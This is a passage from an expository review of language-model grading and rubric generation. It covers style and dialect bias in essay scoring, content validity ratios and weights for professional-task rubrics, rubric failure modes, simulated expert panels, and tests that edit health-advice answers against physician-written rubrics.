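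The human marks are also a weak standard. The researchers assigned the marks themselves, all between 7 and 10, and correlations tend to be low when marks vary so little. In mathematics, the correlation was about zero because both models gave most answers nearly full marks. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models graded mathematics fairly regardless of style, but their sample had few if any half-right answers. Style might matter more in those answers, where a grader must work out what the student meant.

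A rewrite can also change the content by accident. Deng and colleagues altered short science answers and found that replacing words with synonyms reduced agreement more than typos or extra words did. In some cases the new word changed the meaning, so the lower score may have been correct. Turning a careful essay into slang could also make its argument less precise.

More recent models may be less sensitive to non-native phrasing. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference and six other models review the rewritten versions. Versions with features of non-native English received scores similar to those with features of native English, with small differences that varied by model. But the non-native versions were still grammatical, professional English, so the change was milder than in the student essays.

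Confident wording had a stronger and more consistent effect. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones 0.8. The rewriting prompts required the scope and evidence of each claim to stay the same, but caution can be part of a claim, since "the method may work" and "the method works" need different evidence. The cautious versions also did worst on an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, so some of the difference in scores may reflect a change in content.

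### First language and dialect

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, looked for such effects in real essays. Google's Gemma 3, trained further on 480 marked essays, scored all the learners' essays in TOEFL11. Its scores agreed with the published levels of low, medium and high with a QWK of 0.70. But within each level, speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on average than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 5. Of the essays that human markers had rated low, the model placed 52 per cent of the European group's in a higher level, but only 34 per cent of the East Asian group's.

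Gayed offers two explanations. The model may be responding to features of the writer's first language that the rubric doesn't cover, or the three levels may be too broad to show real differences in quality. Gayed's own figures give some support to the second explanation. Across the 11 first languages in the collection, the correlation between a group's share of high-rated essays and how generously the model scored it is 0.94. A group that writes better will probably be nearer the top of each level, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. However, a bias in favour of the stronger groups would produce a similar correlation, and the collection doesn't include the finer human marks that could distinguish the two.

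Perelman describes an older pattern in GRE essays, where e-rater gave African American writers lower scores than human markers did and gave writers from mainland China higher ones. He notes that e-rater was good at detecting non-standard verb forms, which are common in African American English, but missed about half of all article errors. ETS researchers suggested that the high Chinese scores came from coached students reproducing memorised passages, and both explanations could be right.

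A score can change even when the answer stays the same. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT gave the same third-grade essay a higher score when the student was identified as white than when identified as Black. A demonstration with one essay can't show how common or large the effect is, but no rubric could justify different scores for identical text. An overall agreement figure can hide gaps like these, which is why testing companies also compare scores by group.

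### A rubric that puts polished essays ahead

In Park and Han (2026), *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, the only markers were three university students of Korean language and literature. They used a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria to score six essays by school students and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all now old models. The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the school students' essays 53.4, and each marker gave every model a higher average than the school students.

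No automatic grader was involved, so its errors cannot explain the gap. The scores for separate criteria show what the rubric rewarded:

| Criterion | Maximum | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Suitably formal register | 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Complete paragraph structure | 5 | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sufficient evidence | 5 | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
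| Natural Korean phrasing | 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |
| All 16 criteria | 100 | 53.44 | 71.79 | +18.35 |

Spelling and register account for 8.19 points, or 45 per cent of the gap. Every marker gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but the markers disagreed about both. One rated every model's phrasing as more natural than the students', while another did the reverse.

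The models still led by about 10 points when spelling and register were excluded. They also scored higher on evidence, counterarguments and organisation, and they stayed ahead when Park and Han gave content, organisation and expression equal weight. But a higher total doesn't mean they wrote better in every respect.

The markers' beliefs about who wrote each essay may also have influenced their scores. They had helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from models, and they recorded a guess about the source of each new essay while scoring it. The size of the gap is uncertain too, because there were only six student essays.

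The same rubric may rank students reasonably well. The average student total rose from 42.5 in elementary school to 53.8 in middle school and 64.0 in high school, though with only two essays at each level. The models were told to write at the same three levels, but their essays averaged 67.3, 75.5 and 72.6.

Students' spelling and formal writing tend to improve over the same years as their reasoning, so points for correct spelling can help rank students correctly. But a language model usually spells well whether its argument is good or bad, so those points don't distinguish its better essays from its worse ones.

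Suppose a rubric gives up to 50 points for argument and 50 for correct, formal language. Three students earn 40, 30 and 20 points for argument, and the same for language. Their totals of 80, 60 and 40 rank them correctly by argument. The third student then has a model correct the language without changing the argument. The essay's language score rises to 50 and its total to 70, which puts it ahead of the second student's. The markers applied the rubric correctly both times, and a check on the original essays would not have revealed the problem.

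Readability measures have a similar weakness. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) notes that they give higher scores to the long words and sentences typical of model-written text, so students who rely heavily on a model can appear to write better than they do.

### When style belongs in the rubric

Giving half the points to language may be reasonable, since spelling and register are worth assessing in school writing, but it is harder to decide how much they should count. The markers' rubric gives expression 50 of 100 points, while the National Institute of Korean Language framework they adapted gives it 10 of 45. If students have used a model to correct their work, some of those points also reflect the model's corrections. A teacher who wants to know whether students can spell needs to assess them without the model.

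Grammar and vocabulary belong in a test of English as a second language, but not in a test of whether someone can solve an equation. Persuasive essays are less clear-cut, because many rubrics ask for a tone that suits the audience. Under such a rubric, the penalties for slang that Jadhav and colleagues measured could have been correct. They were errors in that experiment because the prompt had excluded style from the grading.

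The same reasoning applies to dialect. A test of formal standard English can take account of non-standard verb forms, but a history exam has no reason to if the meaning is clear. Leaving style out of the history rubric may not be enough, because language models favour standard academic English, as *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) points out, so the scores still need a perturbation test. An answer so garbled that a marker cannot tell what it means can fairly lose credit in any subject.

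When a rubric counts style, a change in style should affect only the criterion that covers it. If an analytic rubric has separate marks for argument and language, making an essay informal should lower the language mark and leave the argument mark unchanged. A perturbation test that records only the total would not show whether the wrong mark changed.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, found that open models often marked grammar and writing conventions more harshly than people did. They suggest estimating the average difference from a small set of human-marked essays and correcting the models' scores by that amount. This works if the models are equally harsh on everyone. If they are harsher on essays with more errors, a fixed correction will be too small for many second-language writers and too large for people who make few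 mistakes.

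## Professional task rubrics checked for content and weights

Perturbation tests and removal tests both need a grader, so an odd result can come from either the grader or the rubric. Aich and colleagues, at the data company Snorkel AI and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, examine rubrics without looking at scores. They check whether each criterion belongs in the rubric and whether its weight matches its importance. Their rubrics are for AI agents doing professional and computing tasks, but the measures come from educational and psychological testing.

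### Votes on whether a criterion is essential

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio in 1975 as a way to decide which items to keep in a test. Experts on the subject rate each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If $n$ of $N$ experts choose "essential", the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The content validity ratio is 1 if every expert chooses "essential", 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do. If four out of five experts choose it, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6.

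A positive ratio means that most of the panel considers the item essential, but in a small panel that can easily happen by chance. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, calculated how many votes an item needs so that experts voting by coin toss would reach that number no more than 5 per cent of the time. In a panel of five, four votes give a ratio of 0.6, but coin tosses would produce four or more votes about 19 per cent of the time, so the panel has to be unanimous. In a panel of 15, the same ratio takes 12 votes, and coin tosses would produce 12 or more less than 2 per cent of the time.

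The ratio measures how many experts call an item essential, not how essential they think it is. It also covers only the items on the list. If a rubric for the balloon question leaves out pressure, the experts don't rate pressure, and the remaining criteria can all still score 1.

### Weights that forgive an essential failure

A rubric can contain the right criteria and still weight them badly. In an invented example, an engineer has to write a memo on whether a damaged bridge should stay open, and the correct answer is to close it. Five experts vote on the criteria:

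| What the memo must do | Points | "Essential" votes (of 5) | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend closing the bridge | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Describe the crack that makes it unsafe | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Estimate the cost of repairs | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Follow the office template | 4 | 0 | −1.0 |

Aich and colleagues compare the order of the weights with that of the votes, using a rank correlation like the one Wu and colleagues used for F1 and accuracy. Here the recommendation has the most votes and the fewest points, and the template has the reverse, so each is three places apart on the two lists. The other two criteria are in the same place on both. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) / (4 × 15) = −0.8, which means the points mostly go to what the experts consider less important.

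A second measure, failure score retention, is the share of the score that an answer keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$,

$$\text{retention}_i = 1 - \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The recommendation is worth 1 point in 10, so its retention is 0.9. A memo that describes the crack, prices the repairs and follows the template, but recommends keeping the bridge open, loses only 10 per cent of the marks. Aich and colleagues give a similar example, in which a memo has to recommend whether to lift a freeze. The recommendation earns 1 point out of 16, while the filename and the headings earn 5 each.

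The rank correlation can fail to reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the weights, not their size. If the four bridge criteria were worth 28, 26, 24 and 22 points out of 100, in the same order as the votes, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the memo with the dangerous recommendation would still get 72.

Retention also has a weakness, because it depends on how finely the author divides the requirements. Suppose the recommendation is worth half the marks, split equally among five criteria: the closure, the date, the reasons, the diversion and the conditions for reopening. Each criterion has a retention of 0.9, which looks lenient. But a memo that recommends keeping the bridge open would fail all five and lose half the marks.

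### How little weights affect agreement

Comparing scores with human marks would rarely reveal that the bridge rubric gives too little weight to recommending closure. If 97 of 100 memos in the sample recommend closing the bridge, the problem can show up only in the scores of the other three.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much weights matter when rubrics rank AI answers. Rubrics commonly weight all criteria equally. In one of the paper's examples, this lets a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France beat the right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. The researchers had GPT-4.1 compare the criteria two at a time and calculated new weights from its choices. On six collections of paired answers, the new weights raised the share of pairs ranked correctly by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Weights can change the order of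 two answers only if each meets some criterion that the other fails, which isn't the case for many pairs.

The weights made more difference when Yang and colleagues used the scores to train three small models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the smallest model won 16.7 per cent of comparisons before training, 19.1 per cent after training with equal weights, and 23.5 per cent after training with the new weights. Similarly, poor weights may hardly affect the ranking of essays already written, but they could matter more once students write to earn the points.

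Agreement can also mislead anyone choosing the weights. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares equal weights with the benchmarks' official weights. The official weights ranked answers less accurately than equal weights in four of ten settings and made no difference in two. This could mean that some official weights are wrong, or that they are right but the grader misjudged the criteria with the most weight. The second explanation is plausible because replacing an older grader with a newer one raised accuracy on one collection from 15 to 37 per cent with the same criteria.

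Another solution is to stop points on one criterion from making up for failure on another. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, requires an agent to meet every criterion in the rubric. Under that rule, the dangerous bridge memo fails, but so does an excellent memo in the wrong template. An all-or-nothing rubric therefore works only if every criterion is essential, which was not true of the generated security-report checklists described earlier.

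### Nine ways a rubric can fail

To find out what goes wrong in rubrics, Aich and colleagues had three human experts criticise 85 of them, some written by people and others by models. GPT-5.2 grouped the criticisms from each round and proposed categories, which the experts revised. They stopped when further rubrics no longer produced new kinds of fault. The result is a list of nine failure modes. The examples below are invented and apply to the balloon question:

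| Group | Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective language | "The explanation is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Reliability | Ungrounded verification | "The new volume is correct", with no volume given |
| Reliability | Non-atomic criterion | One all-or-nothing mark for particle speed, pressure and spelling |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | No credit for explaining the drop in pressure |
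| Content validity | Rigid criterion | The explanation must have exactly three sentences |
| Content validity | Redundant criteria | One mark for "particles slow down", another for "particles lose speed" |
| Content validity | Hackability | A mark for using the word "particles" three times |
| Content validity | Misaligned criterion | A mark for explaining how rubber is made |
| Content validity | Miscalibrated weighting | One mark for the explanation, nine for neat presentation |

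The reliability faults make different graders give different scores, so checking agreement may reveal them. But graders can agree perfectly on a criterion with a content fault, because everyone can count three sentences or find the word "particles".

Several rubrics discussed earlier fit these categories. The generated guppy rubric was misaligned because it rewarded knowledge of genetics, and GPT-4.1's rule about three reasons in an essay could count as rigid or hackable.

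### Good rubrics damaged on purpose

Aich and colleagues then tested whether their measurements could identify the faults. They started with 60 expert-written rubrics for tasks from two benchmarks. *GDPval* (2025) contains professional tasks, such as reviewing how a county's ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks. Terminal-Bench contains tasks that agents complete through a computer's command line, such as writing a program that must produce files in an exact format.

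They made 720 damaged versions of these rubrics. For each of eight failure modes, they damaged about half of the criteria in each of the 60 rubrics, which gives 480 versions. In the other 240, about a quarter or three-quarters of the criteria were damaged. They used a program to delete criteria and a language model to rewrite, merge and duplicate them. A criterion rewritten to be rigid, for example, kept its original requirement but added one exact phrasing or method that the task didn't call for.

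GPT-5.5 rated the clean and damaged rubrics. The measurements included the average content validity ratio, the relevance of the criteria, how much they overlapped and how many there were. A simple linear classifier used these measurements to identify the fault correctly in 75.0 per cent of the 480 half-damaged versions. A leading language model asked to name the fault directly was right in 56.7 per cent, and guessing among the eight faults would be right in 12.5 per cent.

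The comparison favours the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original. The language model saw only the damaged rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong. Someone checking a real rubric has no clean original either. Having the original helps most with the three faults that change the number of criteria. Duplication added 7.3 criteria on average, deletion removed 7.3 and merging removed 3.9, while the other five faults left the number unchanged. An increase is therefore enough to identify duplication, but without the original, a checker can't tell from the number alone whether a rubric with 14 criteria should have 20.

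The content validity ratio was most informative about criteria that reward the wrong thing. For each additional 10% of criteria damaged, the average ratio fell by about 0.16 for hackable criteria, 0.14 for rigid ones and 0.11 for misaligned ones. The ratio could therefore give some idea of how much of a rubric is faulty, as well as whether it has a fault.

Deleting half the criteria barely changed the ratio, because the votes covered only the criteria that remained. A separate measure of how well the rubric represented the task fell only slightly. Merging criteria made them look more relevant on average, and Aich and colleagues warn that a rubric writer could merge criteria to raise any score based on average relevance without improving the rubric. Used alone, these averages would miss much of what Messick called construct underrepresentation.

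The 480 versions don't include the ninth failure mode, miscalibrated weighting, so the 75 per cent figure doesn't cover it. The evidence on weights comes from the original rubrics.

### Ten rubrics with the weights backwards

Of 48 expert-written rubrics, 10 gave more weight to the criteria that the panel considered less essential. If the weights were unrelated to the votes, roughly half of the rubrics should have shown this pattern, so in most cases the rubric writers and the panel seem to have agreed to some extent. With only five voters, one or two votes could turn a weak positive correlation into a negative one.

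On average, an answer that failed one essential criterion kept 95 per cent of its score, in large part because the rubrics were long. They had about 14 criteria each, judging by how many disappeared when the program deleted half. With equal weights, failing one of 14 leaves 93 per cent. An answer that gets the main point wrong will usually fail several related criteria as well, and the 95 per cent figure doesn't include those further losses.

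The main limitation is that the "expert panel" consists of five characters played by a language model, not human experts. For each task, a model reads the instructions, but not the rubric, and writes five one-line profiles. For the ambulance review, these were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a cardiologist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. Each character then votes on the criteria, using prompts that differ only in the profile line.

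The 10 rubrics therefore show a disagreement between the people who wrote them and a model's assessment of what matters. The writers may have made mistakes, or the model's assessment may be wrong about the work.

An author can also have good reasons to give an essential criterion few points. Saving a file in the right place may be essential to a computing task, but nearly every agent does it, so the author may prefer to put the points on the difficult part. Examiners do the same when they give most of the marks for a proof to its hardest step. Lawshe's question is whether a criterion should be in the test, so someone who answers "essential" isn't saying that it should get more points.

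Aich and colleagues checked whether their results depended on GPT-5.5. They had two versions of Claude and one of Gemini rate the clean rubrics and the hackable, rigid and misaligned versions. The average content validity ratio fell by a similar amount with each model, so the drop isn't specific to GPT-5.5. But the check covered only those three kinds of damage, not the finding about weights. It also can't show that human experts would vote the same way, since language models can all be wrong about a profession in the same way.

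### What human experts would add

In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) compared how simulated and human panels rated the items in new questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of sick children. In each round, the panels agreed in 89 to 100 per cent of cases on whether an item was relevant.

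This is weaker support for simulated panels than it appears. In the second round, every simulated expert rated every item in three of the four sections as relevant. The questionnaires had few bad items to catch. If the human panel also approves nearly everything, a simulated panel that approves everything will agree with it almost perfectly, just as a grader that fails every answer can match most of the marks when most answers fail.

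The simulated experts tended to give higher ratings than human experts, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of eight comparisons. Their ratings also varied less. Boone and colleagues suggest that characters played by the same model stay tied to that model's starting point. This is a problem for Ayre and Scally's threshold, which assumes that experts vote independently, because five votes from one model may be little more than one opinion repeated.

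Four of the seven human experts also wanted to remove an item about the doctor's honesty because another item already covered transparency. The ratings did not reveal this overlap because each item looked relevant on its own. The honesty item's combined rating from both panels had been 0.97 in one round and 0.94 in the next.

Older evidence suggests that people and models also find different items easy to judge. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment*, compared ten psychology graduate students with models that turn sentences into vectors. The students were better at matching descriptions of behaviour to personality traits, while the models did better with short descriptive phrases. Criteria for professional work are more like the descriptions of behaviour, but the models tested were far simpler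 than GPT-5.5.

For the ambulance review, a real medical director could point out that an omission which looks minor in the task instructions has led to deaths. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may lack such knowledge in specialised fields such as healthcare. Human experts could also explain their votes. *Calculating CVR* (Genareo, 2023), a guide for educators, recommends leaving space for comments or interviewing the panel afterwards. These explanations would help to distinguish criteria that don't matter from those that matter but are badly worded.

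A human panel wouldn't settle every disagreement. When *GDPval*'s experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation, they agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. But a split vote among people who do the job would at least show that a criterion's importance is open to dispute. To test the weights finding directly, such people could vote on the 10 rubrics, mixed with some of the other 38, without knowing which were which. The authors could then explain the weights that the panel rejected.

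### Use with educational rubrics

The method should suit analytic rubrics in education, which also consist of separate criteria with points attached. Teachers could check a rubric without a grader and before any student has answered the question, when it is still easy to change. For example, if the candy item's four rules count equally, the rule about the physics has a retention of 0.75.

Some educators already collect experts' votes on whether each criterion in a rubric is essential. Jackson State University's *Content Validity Evaluation Form* (2020) applies Lawshe's ratio to each criterion and averages the results. The average should not replace the separate ratios, because a rubric with nine criteria at 1 and one at −1 averages 0.8, even though no expert considers the criterion at −1 essential.

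Teachers can also say directly how much each criterion should count, which avoids treating a vote for "essential" as a weight. *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* (2026) compares the weights that thesis supervisors chose with the default weights in an AI assessment system, and measures how much the supervisors disagreed. If supervisors disagree widely, a gap between their average and the default isn't strong evidence that the default is wrong.

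Aich and colleagues did not test rubrics for student work. Their simulated panel is given only the task, which may not be enough to decide what is essential in an answer to a school question. A ten-year-old who writes that the air in a cold balloon "takes up less room" may have learned everything the lesson covered, while an older student should explain the pressure. A simulated panel would need the curriculum and the age of the class. Nobody has compared such a panel's votes on student rubrics with teachers' votes.

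Holistic rubrics are harder to check in this way because they have no separate weights. A panel could vote on each feature in the description of a top essay, but the votes wouldn't show how to mark an essay with superb evidence and poor organisation. Votes can also miss problems in analytic rubrics with several levels, since a teacher may agree that evidence is essential but think the line between 2 and 3 marks for it is in the wrong place. Even where the votes work well, they support only the content part of a full validity argument.

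## Health-advice rubrics tested by editing the answers

When experts have already written a rubric for a task, researchers can compare a model's rubric with theirs instead of simulating a panel. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health advice. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5, write rubrics for 105 of these conversations. Each model saw only the conversation. The researchers ignored point values and treated every rubric as a checklist of criteria that an answer passes or fails.

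### Two rubrics for a woman in labour

*RubricRAG* prints a physicians' rubric from HealthBench alongside one by Qwen3-14B, an older model. Both grade answers to a woman who writes that she is in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. Both reward an answer that urges transfer to a better-equipped facility and lists danger signs such as heavy bleeding.

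The physicians also reward specific first aid, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first and massaging the uterus for heavy bleeding after the birth. They deduct points for suggesting manoeuvres that a woman in labour cannot perform on herself. Qwen's rubric contains none of this, and one of its criteria requires that the answer not suggest managing any complications at home without professional care.

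Qwen's rubric has another fault, which a reader comparing the wording could easily miss. Five of its ten criteria give negative points for something good, such as not playing down the urgency. The grader adds up the points for every criterion an answer satisfies, so an answer that does everything right gains 17 points, loses 17 and scores zero.

### Similar wording and correlated scores

Researchers usually check a generated rubric against an expert one by comparing their criteria, as Wu and colleagues did with Mixtral's science rubrics, or by scoring the same answers with both and seeing whether the scores correlate.

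To compare two rubrics, *RubricRAG* has a model rate how similar in meaning each criterion in one is to each criterion in the other, from 0 to 9. Averaging each criterion's best score gives precision, recall and F1. The model is given the two criteria but not the patient's question.

With this prompt, Skalnes and colleagues found F1 values of around 0.5. The values fell as low as 0.1 with a stricter prompt, which counts two criteria as a match only if satisfying one guarantees satisfying the other. In the labour example, the physicians' danger signs include severe pain that continues between contractions, while Qwen's include fetal distress. The two criteria are related, but an answer could satisfy one without the other.

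To calculate the correlation, the researchers had eight models answer each question and compared how the two rubrics ranked the answers. The result depends on which models they use, since answers of similar quality are harder to rank than a mix of excellent and terrible ones. When Skalnes and colleagues changed the set of models, the correlation changed, though the order of the three rubric writers stayed fairly stable.

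Even a perfect rank correlation can be misleading. Suppose three answers score 40, 60 and 80 per cent on a generated rubric, and 50, 52 and 54 per cent on the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation is 1, but the best answer beats the worst by 40 points on the generated rubric and by only four on the physicians' rubric.

*RubricRAG* also checks whether a rubric scores a physician's answer above a deliberately bad one. The researchers produce the bad answer by having a model answer the question while following the rubric for an unrelated question. When Skalnes and colleagues repeated this check, even the physicians' own rubrics scored the physician's answer higher only about 60 per cent of the time. The "bad" answers may not have been very bad, since the same method made GPT-5's answers fail only 13 per cent of the physicians' criteria they had previously passed.

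On all of these measures, the three rubric writers scored between 0.3 and 0.75, where 0 is very poor and 1 is the best possible. Only three of the twelve comparisons between them were statistically significant, and Qwen3.8-27B did worse in each. A reader would probably conclude that all three models write mediocre rubrics of similar quality.

#### Closer to the physicians' rubric, but no better at scoring

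*RubricRAG* tried several ways of getting Qwen3-14B to write rubrics for 300 HealthBench questions. It then scored physicians' answers with each set of rubrics and measured how well the scores correlated with those from the physicians' rubrics:

| How Qwen3-14B produced the rubrics | Similarity to physicians' rubrics (F1) | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 0.521 | 0.426 |
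| With random example rubrics | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| With rubrics for similar questions | 0.567 | 0.545 |
| After training to reproduce physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After training with rewards, including one for similarity | 0.551 | 0.331 |

Training with a reward for similarity made the rubrics more similar to the physicians' than those written without examples. But their scores agreed less with the physicians' rubrics than those of any other set, so a team choosing between these two sets by similarity would have picked the worse one for scoring. Similarity is still of some use, since the most similar rubrics also had the highest correlation.

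Models and people can give different scores even when they use the same criteria. In *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), five models from 2024 scored texts using the same criteria as human markers. The models' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.77 to 0.82 for replies in a conversation, but at −0.09 to 0.30 for summaries of biomedical papers.

The models also wrote their own criteria for these summaries. When GPT-4o had only the task description, all of its distinct criteria corresponded to human ones. It also applied its own criteria consistently, giving the same score with and without examples in the prompt 92 per cent of the time. But when different models applied GPT-4o's accuracy criterion to the same summaries, the intraclass correlation was only 0.16, so most of the variation in scores did not come from differences between the summaries. Siro and colleagues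 conclude that the models favour fluent, coherent text over factual correctness in such specialised tasks.

### Editing an answer to pass the other rubric

Skalnes and colleagues propose a different comparison, which they call interventional transfer. If two rubrics measure the same thing, improving an answer on one should also improve it on the other. The perturbation tests described earlier changed a single feature of a student's answer, whereas these edits aim at a whole rubric:

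1. GPT-5.6-Terra answers the patient's question.
2. Gemini 3.8 Flash marks the answer on both the generated rubric and the physicians' rubric. It marks each one three times and takes the majority verdict.
3. GPT-5.6-Terra edits its answer to pass every generated criterion, changing as little as possible. It does not see the physicians' rubric.
4. Gemini marks the edited answer on the physicians' rubric.

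The result is the net number of physicians' criteria gained, as a share of those the original answer failed:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{passed after the edit} - \text{passed before}}{\text{failed before}}$$

In an invented example, the physicians' rubric has ten criteria, and the original answer passes six and fails four. The edited answer passes two of those four but fails one of the original six, because the edit removed something the physicians wanted. It passes seven in total, so the gain is (7 − 6) / 4 = 0.25.

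The researchers add up the criteria from all the questions before dividing. If the answer to a second question fails six of the physicians' criteria and the edit fixes none of them, the combined gain is 1/10, or 0.10.

GPT-5.6-Terra also edits the original answer to fail every generated criterion. The loss is the share of the physicians' criteria passed by the original answer that the edited answer fails. If the answer in the example goes from passing six to passing two, the loss is 4 / 6, or 0.67. The researchers then swap the rubrics, editing answers to pass or fail the physicians' criteria and measuring the change on the generated rubric.

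### Detecting bad answers and guiding improvement

Each combination tests a different use of a generated rubric:

| Edit | Use it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Guiding improvement | Answers gained 11% of the physicians' criteria they had failed with Opus 5's rubrics, and no significant share with the other two |
| Pass every physicians' criterion | Recognising a better answer | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
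| Fail every generated criterion | Giving warnings that can be trusted | Answers lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had passed |
| Fail every physicians' criterion | Noticing a worse answer | Answers lost 40–65% of the generated criteria they had passed |

Editing answers to satisfy Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics did not improve their scores on the physicians' rubrics. Opus 5's rubrics did 11 percentage points better than Qwen's, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 17. DeepSeek's rubrics fell in between and weren't statistically distinguishable from either of the others.

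DeepSeek's rubrics were the best at detecting worse answers, 10 points ahead of both Qwen's (interval 5 to 14) and Opus 5's (6 to 14). But a low score on Opus 5's rubrics was a more reliable sign of a worse answer than a low score on DeepSeek's, by 6 points (3 to 10). So which model writes the best rubrics depends on what people will use them for, and the usual measures did not show this.

#### Why answers got worse together but not better together

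Part of the difference may come from the size of the edits. Edits that made an answer fail every generated criterion cut it to 42 per cent of its original length on average, and edits that made it fail all the physicians' criteria cut it to 62 per cent. Deleting more than half of an answer would lower its score on almost any rubric. The edits to pass a rubric changed far fewer words and made the answers longer.

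The researchers also edited the original answers for one criterion at a time, which shortened them by only 8 per cent when the aim was to fail. When an edit made a failing answer pass a generated criterion, its score on the physicians' rubric did not improve in 82 to 87 per cent of cases. When an edit made a passing answer fail, the score did not decline in 47 to 57 per cent. The difference therefore doesn't depend on cutting answers in half. But edits to fail a criterion changed about twice as many words as edits to pass one, so the size of the edits may explain some of it.

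Skalnes and colleagues suggest that the generated criteria an answer already passes are more like the physicians' criteria than those it fails. On the 0-to-9 scale, generated criteria that the answers passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the physicians' closest criterion, compared with about 3.5 for those they failed.

The labour rubrics show how this could happen. Any competent answer will recommend transfer and list danger signs, so it already meets the criteria the rubrics share. Qwen3-14B's rubric omits some of the physicians' other criteria, such as raising the hips and massaging the uterus. Editing an answer to meet Qwen3-14B's criterion against home management might even remove such advice.

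### Students who write to a rubric

Students who write to a rubric find out what earns credit and add it, much as GPT-5.6-Terra did when it edited its answers to pass. If the HealthBench result carries over, a teacher could use a model's rubric to identify weak essays, but students who satisfied every criterion might improve very little by the teacher's own standard. This is an inference, since the study looked at AI answers to health questions and involved no students.

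The result could be better for students. GPT-5.6-Terra is a strong model, so its answers may already have met most of the requirements that both rubrics share. A student's first draft may still be missing some of those, and satisfying the generated rubric would then help. GPT-5.6-Terra was also told to change as little as possible, while a student asked to explain why the pressure in a balloon falls may learn the physics.

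Training may also have a different effect from editing, because it changes how a model answers many questions rather than just one answer. Skalnes and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on generated rubrics improved when graded with expert rubrics.

But students have a reason to find the easiest way to satisfy a criterion, as with the essay rule that rewarded a third reason. A teacher could test a rubric by revising a few old essays until they satisfy it, then asking a colleague who hasn't seen the rubric to mark both versions.

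### Failing work that is nearly complete

A rubric can also mislead people whose work is already good by failing it over something that doesn't matter. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 259 spreadsheet tasks, such as repairing a financial model.

Three models attempted each task. An attempt counted as nearly complete if at least 95 per cent of the cells it was supposed to change matched a reference workbook, and as wrong if fewer than 80 per cent did. GPT-5.6 Sol then graded the attempts with two sets of rubrics it had written. It wrote one set from the task and the original spreadsheet alone. For the other, it could also see how the reference workbook differed from the original, and a program tested each rubric on an attempt and revised it if there were problems.

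| Rubrics | Nearly complete work failed (of 331) | Wrong work passed (of 312) |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the task alone | 6.6% | 42.6% |
| RubricCraft | 2.4% | 29.5% |

In one task, the model had to find errors in a workbook, including fixed numbers that should have been formulas. It replaced the number 0.053 with a link to another cell containing the same value. The benchmark's automatic checker counted this as an error, although the instructions had asked for this kind of change. RubricCraft's rubric explicitly accepted equivalent links and gave full marks.

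The rubrics written from the task alone were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the required fixes, 57 per cent compared with 46. But they contradicted 14.0 per cent of the benchmark's requirements, compared with 2.6 per cent for RubricCraft's, so their wider coverage did not make them better for grading.

The improvement seems to have come mainly from the reference workbook and a better prompt, because RubricCraft's first drafts graded about as well as its revised rubrics. Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried revising the rubrics against attempts from all three models. These revisions covered more of the required fixes, but some caused the rubric to accept a mistake that all three models had made. A teacher who adjusts a rubric to fit what most of the class wrote could accept a common misconception in the same way.

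The reference workbooks contain errors too. AI agents audited 19 tasks where only the attempts from several models had led to a revision, and found the reference wrong on 11. Some of the work that a rubric passed but that was counted as wrong may therefore have been right.

### The physicians' rubric as the standard

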